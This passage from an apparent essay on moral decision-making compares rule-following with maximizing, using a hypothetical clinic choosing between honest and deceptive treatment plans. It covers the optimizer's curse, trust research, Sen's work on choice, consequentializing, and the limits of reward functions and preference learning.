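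The two sides also disagreed about people with brain damage that affects their emotions, who make utilitarian judgements much more often than other people. Bazerman and Greene took this as a sign that emotion leads the rest of us away from what we really prefer. Bennis and colleagues pointed out that patients with similar damage often make disastrous decisions in their own lives, although they can still weigh costs and benefits. That makes such patients an odd model of good decision-making, even though it doesn't show that their moral judgements are wrong.

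In his commentary *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), Barry Schwartz took a position between the two. He agreed that cost-benefit analysis often "substitutes counting for thinking," but thought the same limits apply to decision making in general. Rules have these limits too, because someone has to decide which rule fits a situation.

In *Moral rules*, Baron replied that difficulty can't explain his results, because participants had to do no more than see which of two numbers was larger. This is a good answer about the experiments, but it doesn't help the clinic's director, who has to find the numbers first. To decide which method works better for her, researchers would need to follow real decisions in which rules and calculations led to different choices, and compare the outcomes. No one in this debate offered such a comparison across many decisions.

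### The plan that looks best

Calculation has another problem, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, because that option is likely to be one whose value they overestimated.

Suppose the clinic compares three plans, each of which would in fact save 90 patients. The director doesn't know this and has to estimate. Her estimates are right on average, but they have a random error with a standard deviation of 6 patients. The highest of three such estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, so she will typically choose a plan that seems to save

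90 + 0.85 × 6 ≈ 95

and then save 90. The disappointment grows with the number of plans she considers.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations | In patients, if one standard deviation is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers plans of different value. Write e for a plan's estimated value and v for its true value. Let c be the plan the director chooses and b the plan that is truly best. Then

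e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than c. The last term is the error in the estimate for b, which is zero on average, so the average overestimate of the chosen plan can't be below zero.

The curse is weaker when the plans' true values differ more, because the best plan is easier to identify. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the director picks the best 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When they are three standard deviations apart, she picks the best 98% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.07. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper. Their original simulation contained an error and had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

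Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat estimates sceptically, by combining each one with what was already known about such options. In the simplest version,

revised estimate = m + w × (e − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

m is the average number of patients that plans of this kind save, τ is how much the plans' true results vary, and σ is the typical error in an estimate. If such plans save 90 patients on average, and τ and σ are both 6, then w is 0.5, and the estimate for a deceptive plan expected to save 95 is revised to 92.5.

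Even after this correction, a maximizer would choose the deceptive plan over an honest plan that is certain to save 90 patients, because the deceptive plan saves an expected 92.5. But the correction can change the decision of someone who gives honesty some weight. If the director considers the lie as bad as three deaths, she would accept it for an apparent gain of five patients but not for an expected gain of two and a half.

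Even a maximizer will choose the honest plan if deceptive schemes have gone badly enough in the past. If those schemes saved only 84 patients on average, the revised estimate for the deceptive plan is 84 + 0.5 × (95 − 84) = 89.5, slightly below the honest plan's 90. This calculation illustrates Baron's point about terrorists. As Ben-Haim notes of the general method, the probabilities are hard to obtain, and few clinics keep records of how their deceptions turned out.

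A rule against lying also shortens the list of plans, so the director has fewer chances to be misled by a random overestimate. But the rule may exclude a plan that really would save more people, so the optimizer's curse alone can't justify it.

### Whom people trust

People may also benefit from refusing to sacrifice others because it makes them seem trustworthy. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), using experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Participants read how another person had responded to dilemmas such as the footbridge, then rated that person's character. Some also played a game in which they could give money to the person, who would receive a larger sum and decide how much to return.

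Participants considered people who refused to push a man to his death to save five others more moral and trustworthy than people who would push him. They also handed over more money to those who refused, and were more confident of getting some back. Among people who would sacrifice one person, participants trusted those who found the decision difficult more than those who found it easy. When the potential victim had said whether he wanted to live or was willing to die, participants favoured whoever respected his wishes, even if that meant killing him. Apparently they valued respect for the individual, not just obedience to a rule against killing.

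A 2017 replication by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets confirmed the main finding. But Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) found that the trust may be misplaced. In their experiments, people expected those who refused to sacrifice someone to be more trustworthy and generous in games with money, but those who refused were no more trustworthy or generous than those who accepted the sacrifice. This doesn't prove that people are wrong to be wary, because someone who is honest with a stranger's money might still be willing to kill that stranger to save five others.

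In 2021, Everett and an international team published a study of trust in political leaders, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. Participants rated leaders who took positions on dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic, and voted for one to look after a charity donation that the leader would have a chance to steal from. They had less trust in leaders who accepted harm to a few people for the benefit of many, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally instead of putting their own country first. Utilitarianism supports both positions, so people apparently distrust a willingness to harm more than a wish to do the most good, as they did with artificial advisers.

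Everett, Pizarro and Crockett suggest that such trust helps explain why people have deontological intuitions. If our ancestors preferred partners who would not sacrifice them, people who were strongly reluctant to harm others would have found more partners and done better. On this account, the intuitions are useful to those who have them, whether or not they lead to the best results for everyone.

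### When the outcome is certain and nobody is watching

All these benefits of following rules depend on the chance of a mistake or on other people's reactions. The clinic example rules out both, so Hare's archangel would choose Deceptive 95.

People still apply their rules when the usual benefits disappear. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, participants set a penalty for a company whose product had injured someone. The researchers told them that the amount could not affect anyone's future behaviour, because the penalty would be secret and the company was insured and going out of business. Participants still imposed penalties. In another version, a higher penalty would make the company stop selling its product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty as when a higher penalty would make companies improve their products.

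Baron considers this a clear case of people applying a rule beyond its purpose. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment would say that deterrence was never the only purpose of punishment. The participants also knew that a researcher would read their answers. Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell argue in *Situated Social Identities Constrain Morally Defensible Choices* (2010) that people in such experiments mainly want to give answers they can defend to others. It is therefore hard to know what they would do if nobody were watching.

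If people object to lying because honest people attract partners, they would object whether or not lying is wrong in itself, so their objection is weaker evidence that it is wrong. But evolution can equally explain why people think suffering is bad, and consequentialists don't give up that belief. To explain away only the deontological convictions, Baron and Greene need an independent reason to think that outcomes are what matter. Baron tries to provide one with his story about the first morality, but someone who rejects the story can keep the convictions.

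Usefulness also gives the convictions limited support. Patients want a doctor who would be honest even if she were sure that a lie would never come out. A consequentialist who agrees with Railton about character may therefore want doctors to be firmly honest, even if this occasionally leads one of them to let five people die. This is a reason to train doctors to be honest, but it doesn't show that a doctor who refuses to lie in that rare case has done the right thing. Showing that requires one of the principled defences of constraints.

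People's judgements support her only inconsistently. Baron's participants preferred harmful omissions to less harmful acts even when the two cases were side by side, but Bartels found that the distinction stopped affecting approval when people judged both officials together.

It is much harder to call a process-based judgement a mistake when the clinic chooses between the two plans that save 90 patients. Baron asks why anyone should follow a rule that harms people more than necessary, but choosing Honest 90 over Deceptive 90 for the sake of honesty harms nobody, so even a maximizer can't object to it.

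## Can concern for process be built into what is maximized?

A maximizer whose objective counts only patients saved is indifferent between Honest 90 and Deceptive 90. If the objective also includes a penalty for each deception, the maximizer will prefer Honest 90, and if the penalty is large enough, it will prefer Honest 90 to Deceptive 95 as well. This is the strongest reply to the argument against maximizing. Step 2 of that argument is that a maximizer ranks options by expected outcome alone. A defender of maximizing can accept this and add that an outcome may include the way it came about, so a maximizer ignores process only if process is left out of its objective.

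### The garden chair

Sen (1997) developed this idea in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He imagines a guest who arrives at a garden party and sees which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host led him to it, but if he has to choose for himself, he takes a worse chair because he doesn't want to be someone who rushes for the best one.

If we look only at who sits where, the guest seems to want the good chair and to turn it down. Sen calls this description of the result the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process, and in particular who did the choosing. The guest might rank three comprehensive outcomes like this:

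1. The host gives him the best chair.
2. He chooses an ordinary chair.
3. He chooses the best chair.

When the choice is his, the first outcome isn't available, so he picks the second. He is therefore maximizing, even though he ends up in a worse chair.

At the clinic, "95 patients live and nobody lied" and "95 patients live and the staff lied" are the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. Unlike procedural utility, this distinction doesn't depend on how anyone feels, so it also covers the patient who never finds out about the lie. Dr Chang could likewise rank a cure that follows a fair coin toss above the same cure without one.

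Whether this still counts as consequentialism depends on the definition. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, discusses Sen's view that we should judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. On this view, a fasting person differs from a starving one, although both are malnourished, because only the fasting person could have eaten. By one definition, a consequentialist view considers only outcomes. Qizilbash argues that Sen's view may fit this definition if "outcomes" means comprehensive outcomes, but not if it means culmination outcomes. Sen cared little about the label and preferred the term "consequential evaluation."

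### The last mango

Choices can also depend on what else is on offer, which Sen calls *menu dependence*. Suppose a guest may take one piece of fruit from a bowl before passing it on. He likes mangoes more than apples but thinks it rude to take the last mango. He takes an apple if the bowl holds one mango and two apples, but a mango if it holds two of each.

This breaks *basic contraction consistency*, a standard condition for consistent choice. Under this condition, if someone chooses x from a menu T, and we then remove some of the other options to leave a menu S, he must still choose x from S. Call the mangoes m₁ and m₂ and the apples a₁ and a₂.

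1. The larger menu is T = {m₁, m₂, a₁, a₂}, and the guest chooses m₁.
2. Removing m₂ leaves S = {m₁, a₁, a₂}, which still contains m₁.
3. The condition therefore requires him to choose m₁ from S.
4. He chooses a₁ instead.

No way of scoring the pieces of fruit can produce both choices. His choice from T requires V(m₁) to be greater than V(a₁), and his choice from S requires the opposite.

Economists use the condition to check whether someone's choices come from a stable ranking. A diner who orders fish, then switches to steak on hearing that the chicken is unavailable, seems confused. The guest's choices do fit a stable ranking once his options are described more fully. He prefers a mango that isn't the last one to an apple, and an apple to the last mango, so he is maximizing.

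Sen warns against making this repair automatically. We could redescribe every option to include the menu it came from, so that m₁ becomes "m₁ chosen from T" in one case and "m₁ chosen from S" in the other. Because these count as different options, nothing that someone chooses from T is ever available in S. The condition can then never fail, but only because it never applies. The confused diner would pass as easily as the polite guest, and we would learn nothing about how either of them chooses by calling them a maximizer.

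Adding only the details that someone has a reason to care about avoids this. People have a reason to care whether a mango is the last one, but probably not whether it came from a bowl of four pieces. The clinic's director would record whether a plan involves a lie, but not what day of the week she thought of it. But someone must first judge which parts of a process matter, and the formula for maximizing doesn't provide a way to do that.

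### Preferences and self-imposed constraints

The guest might want the last mango as much as ever but rule it out, rather than prefer the apple. In Section 6 of his paper, Sen compares these two explanations. A person with a self-imposed constraint first narrows the menu S to a permitted part, K(S), and then picks what he likes best from it. A maximizer limited by side constraints follows the same two stages.

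Sen showed that the two explanations are formally equivalent. For any constraint, we can construct a ranking that produces the same choices from the full menu without the constraint. We only have to rank everything outside K(S) below everything inside it. If the constraint depends on the menu, as it does with mangoes, the ranking must depend on it too.

Sen thought the distinction still mattered despite this equivalence. The constructed ranking is an "as if" preference, which the guest may not have in any ordinary sense. If he avoided the last mango because he disliked it, he would be sorry to find it on his plate, whereas if he only thought it rude to take, he would be pleased when the host insisted. Someone watching him choose fruit couldn't tell which reason he had, but the complaint about deliberation concerns this kind of difference in reasons.

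### Can every moral theory become a kind of maximizing?

Philosophers have turned the same idea into a general project, *consequentializing*, which tries to restate any moral theory as maximizing some ranking. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, or one so bad that nothing else can make up for it if the ban is absolute. The restated theory must permit and forbid the same acts as the original.

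Brown argues that some moral theories can't be restated as theories that maximize something. If they all could, as some philosophers have suspected, consequentialism would have no content of its own. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in any situation, the right acts are those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

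| Condition | What it requires | A theory that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | If two people face the same options, the same options are right for both | Side constraints |
| No moral dilemmas | At least one option is always right | Absolute rules that can conflict |
| Dominance | If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong wherever x is available | Doing what is good enough |

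Side constraints fail the first condition. Under a constraint against lying, Dr Adams should choose a world in which only Dr Brook lies over one in which only Dr Adams lies, and Dr Brook should choose the reverse. No single ranking can match both choices, because it would have to place each world above the other.

Absolute rules can fail the second. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids both lying and breaking a confidence, and a patient asks a doctor a question to which any response, even silence, would do one or the other. Everything the doctor could do is wrong. A complete ranking of a finite number of options always has at least one option at the top, so it can't reproduce this verdict.

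Brown illustrates the third condition with a theory that counts an act as right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best act available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If they produce 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so both 100 and 80 are right. Maximizing a fixed ranking can't produce both results, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80, and 80 would then be wrong whenever 100 was available.

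The polite guest also fails this condition if we describe only the fruit. But Brown's outcomes are entire worlds, which would ordinarily include what was left in the bowl. His proof works only if the same world can appear in different situations, and he assumes that any set of worlds can form a menu for anyone. He admits that this is unrealistic, and that agent neutrality would rule nothing out if no world open to one person were ever open to another. By the same reasoning, dominance would rule nothing out if each world included its own menu. A consequentializer could escape both conditions in this way, but Sen's warning would apply.

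### A separate ranking for each person

Most consequentializers prefer to avoid the first condition in a different way, by giving each person their own ranking. Dr Adams's ranking places her own lies lowest, and Dr Brook's does the same with his. Brown compares this to a race in which two runners share the aim of winning, although one's success is the other's failure. But he thinks such theories give each person something different to maximize, so they do not fit the idea that everybody ought to maximize one thing, the good.

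Other philosophers disagree about what this means for consequentialism and deontology. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, argues against Brown that constraints are logically consistent with a value that is the same for everyone. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontologists need not give different people different aims or disagree with consequentialists about which acts are right. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, rejects Dougherty's view of deontology. He defends a form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes separately for each person, which he thinks fits common-sense morality at least as well as its rivals.

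This dispute matters less for maximizers than for consequentialism. A maximizer needs an objective fixed in advance, but not everyone has to share that objective. The clinic's director can aim to tell as few lies as possible herself, just as a company can aim at its own profit. A maximizer also has to act even in a moral dilemma, so Brown's second limit doesn't put it at a particular disadvantage. The third limit excludes people who settle for what is good enough, but few complaints about process depend on doing that. Brown's proof therefore leaves plenty of room to build concern for process into a maximizer's objective.

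### The same choices for different reasons

If the restatement succeeds, it may answer the objection or only put it in different terms. Brown raises a related worry with an analogy. If someone hires you to paint a red house blue and you build an otherwise identical blue house next door, the original is still red. Similarly, a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as a deontological one is still a different theory. Brown thinks consequentializers can avoid this problem, but only by using "the good" to mean whatever ought to be maximized, instead of what people ordinarily mean by it. He also requires only that the verdicts match, so the restated theory need not explain *why* a lie is wrong.

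Objections to means are mostly answered if the new objective leads to the same choices the objectors would make. If it leads the clinic to choose Honest 90, the patient hears the truth about her treatment, which is a real gain for her whatever philosophers call the method.

Even when lies count against a plan, people can still object to how the decision maker deliberates. A director who subtracts ten lives for each lie will be honest today because the plan that involves lying scores 85 and the honest plan scores 90. The patient might reasonably feel that the director owed her honesty whatever the scores were. A director who ranks every lie below every honest plan no longer trades lies against lives, but still treats her as a feature of an outcome. Whether she should mind depends on the earlier question of whether some thoughts are objectionable even when they lead to the right act.

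The defender also concedes step 1, that people judge a decision partly by its process, by writing that concern into the objective. The original argument still applies to any maximizer that counts only lives or only profit. The reply shows that the fault in those cases lies in the objective rather than in picking the highest score, but it is a good answer only if somebody can write down a better objective.

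### What should a lie cost?

The simplest change is a penalty. The director could score each plan as

patients saved − k × deceptions

where k is the number of lives that one deception counts against.

| Penalty (k) | Honest 90 | Deceptive 95 | Deceptive 90 | Patients a deceptive plan must save to beat Honest 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 91 |
| 3 | 90 | 92 | 87 | 94 |
| 10 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 101 |

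Any penalty for lying above zero breaks the tie between the two plans that save 90. With a penalty of 3, Deceptive 95 still wins by 92 to 90. With a penalty of 10, it loses by 85 to 90, but a lie that saved 101 patients would win by 91 to 90. Threshold deontologists think this way, and someone who would tell one lie to save five people but not to save two could use a penalty of 3.

A strict constraint rules out deceptive plans however many patients they save. A large penalty can have the same effect if the stakes are limited. If the clinic has 200 patients, no plan can save more than 200, so a penalty of 201 ranks every deceptive plan below even an honest plan that saves nobody. But the patient's protection then depends on the size of the clinic. If it merged with a hospital with thousands of patients, the same penalty would permit some lies.

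### When deception is only probable

Penalties and constraints differ more when the director is unsure whether a plan involves deception. Brown ignores probability for simplicity, but a real decision maker has to consider it. Suppose a new plan saves 95 patients, and the staff will have to lie only if one patient asks a particular question. Let p be the probability that she asks it.

If the penalty is k and the probability that she asks is p, the plan's expected score is 95 − kp, so it beats Honest 90 when p is less than 5/k. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 10 and about 2.5% for a penalty of 201.

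A strict constraint doesn't specify how to treat a small chance of deception. The director could refuse any plan with any chance of deception, but that may rule out every plan, since a nurse might lie to a patient under any of them. She could instead choose the plan with the lowest chance of deception and use the number of patients saved only to break ties. But then she would let 40 more people die to reduce that chance from two in a million to one in a million.

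She could also ignore chances below some level, such as 5%. But suppose that two wards each adopt a plan with a 4% chance of deception. Each plan is acceptable by itself. The chance of at least one deception, if the wards are independent, is

1 − 0.96² = 7.8%

so the two together are unacceptable. With 100 wards the chance is over 98%. Whether the director may go ahead depends on whether she counts this as one decision or many, which seems an odd thing for a patient's rights to depend on. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of problem for absolutist moral theories in 2006.

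A deontologist can reduce the problem by looking at what the director intends. If she tells the staff to lie when the patient asks, she has already decided to deceive, and the constraint could forbid this no matter how unlikely the patient is to ask. If a nurse lies against the director's instructions, the nurse is the one who has lied. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover cases where the director is unsure whether what she is about to say is misleading. She still needs some rule for dealing with that uncertainty, and a very high penalty on deception is easier to apply than a strict constraint.

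### Whose lies count?

The objective must also specify whose deceptions to count. If the aim is "fewest deceptions by anyone", a doctor should tell one lie to prevent five colleagues from telling one each. A constraint against lying would forbid that lie, so building the constraint into the objective this way reverses it in exactly the cases that produce the paradox of deontology. Hammerton contrasts two rules that differ in the same way: each person must not kill the innocent, and each person must minimize the killing of the innocent.

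If the objective counts only the doctor's own deceptions, it no longer requires her to lie to prevent her colleagues' lies, but it can still require her to lie now to prevent her own later ones. Suppose that unless she lies today, she will tell five equally serious lies next week. She would have to lie today to minimize her own deceptions.

| Objective | Lie once to prevent five lies by colleagues? | Lie today to prevent five lies of her own next week? |
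|---|---|---|
| Fewest deceptions by anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Fewest deceptions by me | No | Yes |
| No deception by me now | No | No |

A rule can therefore depend on the time of acting as well as on the person. Hammerton calls such rules *moment-relative*. He argues that once deontologists specify their constraints exactly, they face one of three problems. Their theory may be a version of consequentialism that ranks outcomes separately for each person, it may fail to recommend a single act where common sense requires one, or it may include an implausible principle against adding up harms.

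The last row of the table best matches what most people mean when they say that a doctor must not lie. A maximizer can follow this rule, but its objective then looks much like a plain prohibition, and it does little maximizing until it has ruled out the deceptive plans.

### Too many rules to list

People object to more than deception. Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that anyone could constrain a maximizer to respect all moral rules, because a great many rules may bear on any moral trade-off, the rules often conflict, and people rank them in ways that are hard to describe or predict. They add that people hold different moral values. Their studies did not test this argument, since none tried to list the rules for any decision.

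The number of rules isn't a serious problem by itself. Hospitals already have long codes of conduct, and people don't consider a code useless because it leaves something out. A clinic that penalized only deception, coercion and discrimination would avoid much of what its patients fear. A list can therefore help even if, as the doubt suggests, no list will satisfy everyone.

But gaps in the list of penalties matter more for a maximizer than for an ordinary person. A doctor who knows she mustn't lie will usually see that she also shouldn't mislead a patient with carefully chosen truths. A maximizer penalized only for false statements will mislead the patient that way whenever doing so saves one more patient. If somebody adds a penalty for that too, the maximizer may get the best results by discussing the treatment while the patient is too drowsy to follow. It searches for the plan with the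 best results, and it judges any plan the penalties don't cover by results alone.

Conflicts between rules are harder to deal with. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and any pair might conflict. People don't seem to have a single order of priority that would settle every case. Most would tell a small lie to keep a promise to a dying patient, but would break a small promise to avoid telling a serious lie. Weights handle this better than a fixed order, since a grave breach of one rule can count for more than a slight breach of another. But somebody has to choose the weights, and no list can represent people's weights accurately if those weights aren't stable. They may not be, since Bartels's students judged the same officials differently when they saw them side by side.

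A human director faces the same conflicts, so they are a reason to prefer her to a maximizer only if she handles them better. She may, because she can decide each conflict when it arises and she knows the details. But she may also decide it to suit herself, which is harder to do with weights that other people can inspect beforehand.

### Tasks that rewards can't express

Computer scientists have studied how far an objective can capture what people want from a machine. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximize the total. The reward usually depends only on the present situation and the act, not on what happened before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can express every task. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, as a ranking of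 ways of behaving, or as a ranking of the sequences of events that might result. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express. They also gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

Equal treatment illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a machine assigns two patients, one after the other, a long or a short appointment each, and the only requirement is to treat them alike. Let r₁ be the reward for the first appointment and r₂ the reward for the second.

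- Long–long must beat long–short, so r₂(long) > r₂(short).
- Short–short must beat short–long, so r₂(short) > r₂(long).

No reward can satisfy both. The obvious remedy is to add the history to the description of the situation, so that the second reward can depend on what the first patient got. This is Sen's remedy for the mango, and it works for the same reason. It also has the same drawback, because a machine that must keep track of everything that might matter to fairness has far more situations to learn about.

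If nobody can write down the objective, a machine might learn it from people's choices. A common method is to describe one case at a time and ask which of two decisions a person prefers. Flanigan and Si show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that this method can miss concerns about the whole pattern of decisions. Someone who cares only that two patients get the same treatment can't say whether the second should have a long appointment without knowing what the first had. Flanigan and Si prove that such questions can't detect some of these concerns at all, even if the researcher knows that people may have them.

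The same questions also hide conflicts within one person. Flanigan and Si use *internal pluralism* to mean that a person judges a decision rule by several priorities, which each carry authority for her and can clash. A person asked whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or her mother may have no answer she can endorse. If the researcher makes her choose anyway, the machine may treat an arbitrary answer as a considered one. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people for their priorities directly, though this brings back the work of listing rules.

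Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, give an example of an objective that does produce a fair procedure, in one sense of the term. In a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, a decision maker repeatedly picks from several options and learns how much reward each gives. In their version, each option rewards everyone in a group, but by different amounts. The options' chances of being picked add up to 1. They call a procedure fair if this total can be divided into equal shares, one for each person, with each share going entirely to that person's favourite options.

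Suppose two people want option A and a third wants option B, and the decision maker picks A with probability p. Each person's *decision share* is the probability that a favourite of theirs is picked, so the shares are p, p and 1 − p. Maximizing their sum, 1 + p, means always picking A. Caiata and colleagues prove that maximizing the product of the shares always gives a fair procedure. Here the product is p²(1 − p), which is highest when p is 2/3, so each person controls a third of the decision. If a favourite is worth 1 and the other option 0, total expected benefit falls from 2 to about 1.67. In Caiata and colleagues' experiments, the losses in outcomes were small.

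The losses can be large in other cases. Suppose three friends have different favourite restaurants, each worth 1 to the friend who likes it and nothing to the other two, and a fourth restaurant is worth 0.9 to everybody. The fair procedure picks each favourite a third of the time and never picks the fourth, so each friend gets 0.33 on average instead of 0.9. The researchers accept such losses in exchange for equal influence. But friends who really had a say would probably talk it over and go to the fourth restaurant. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the objective gives everyone an equal share of decision control but no process control, because nobody can argue their case to the others.
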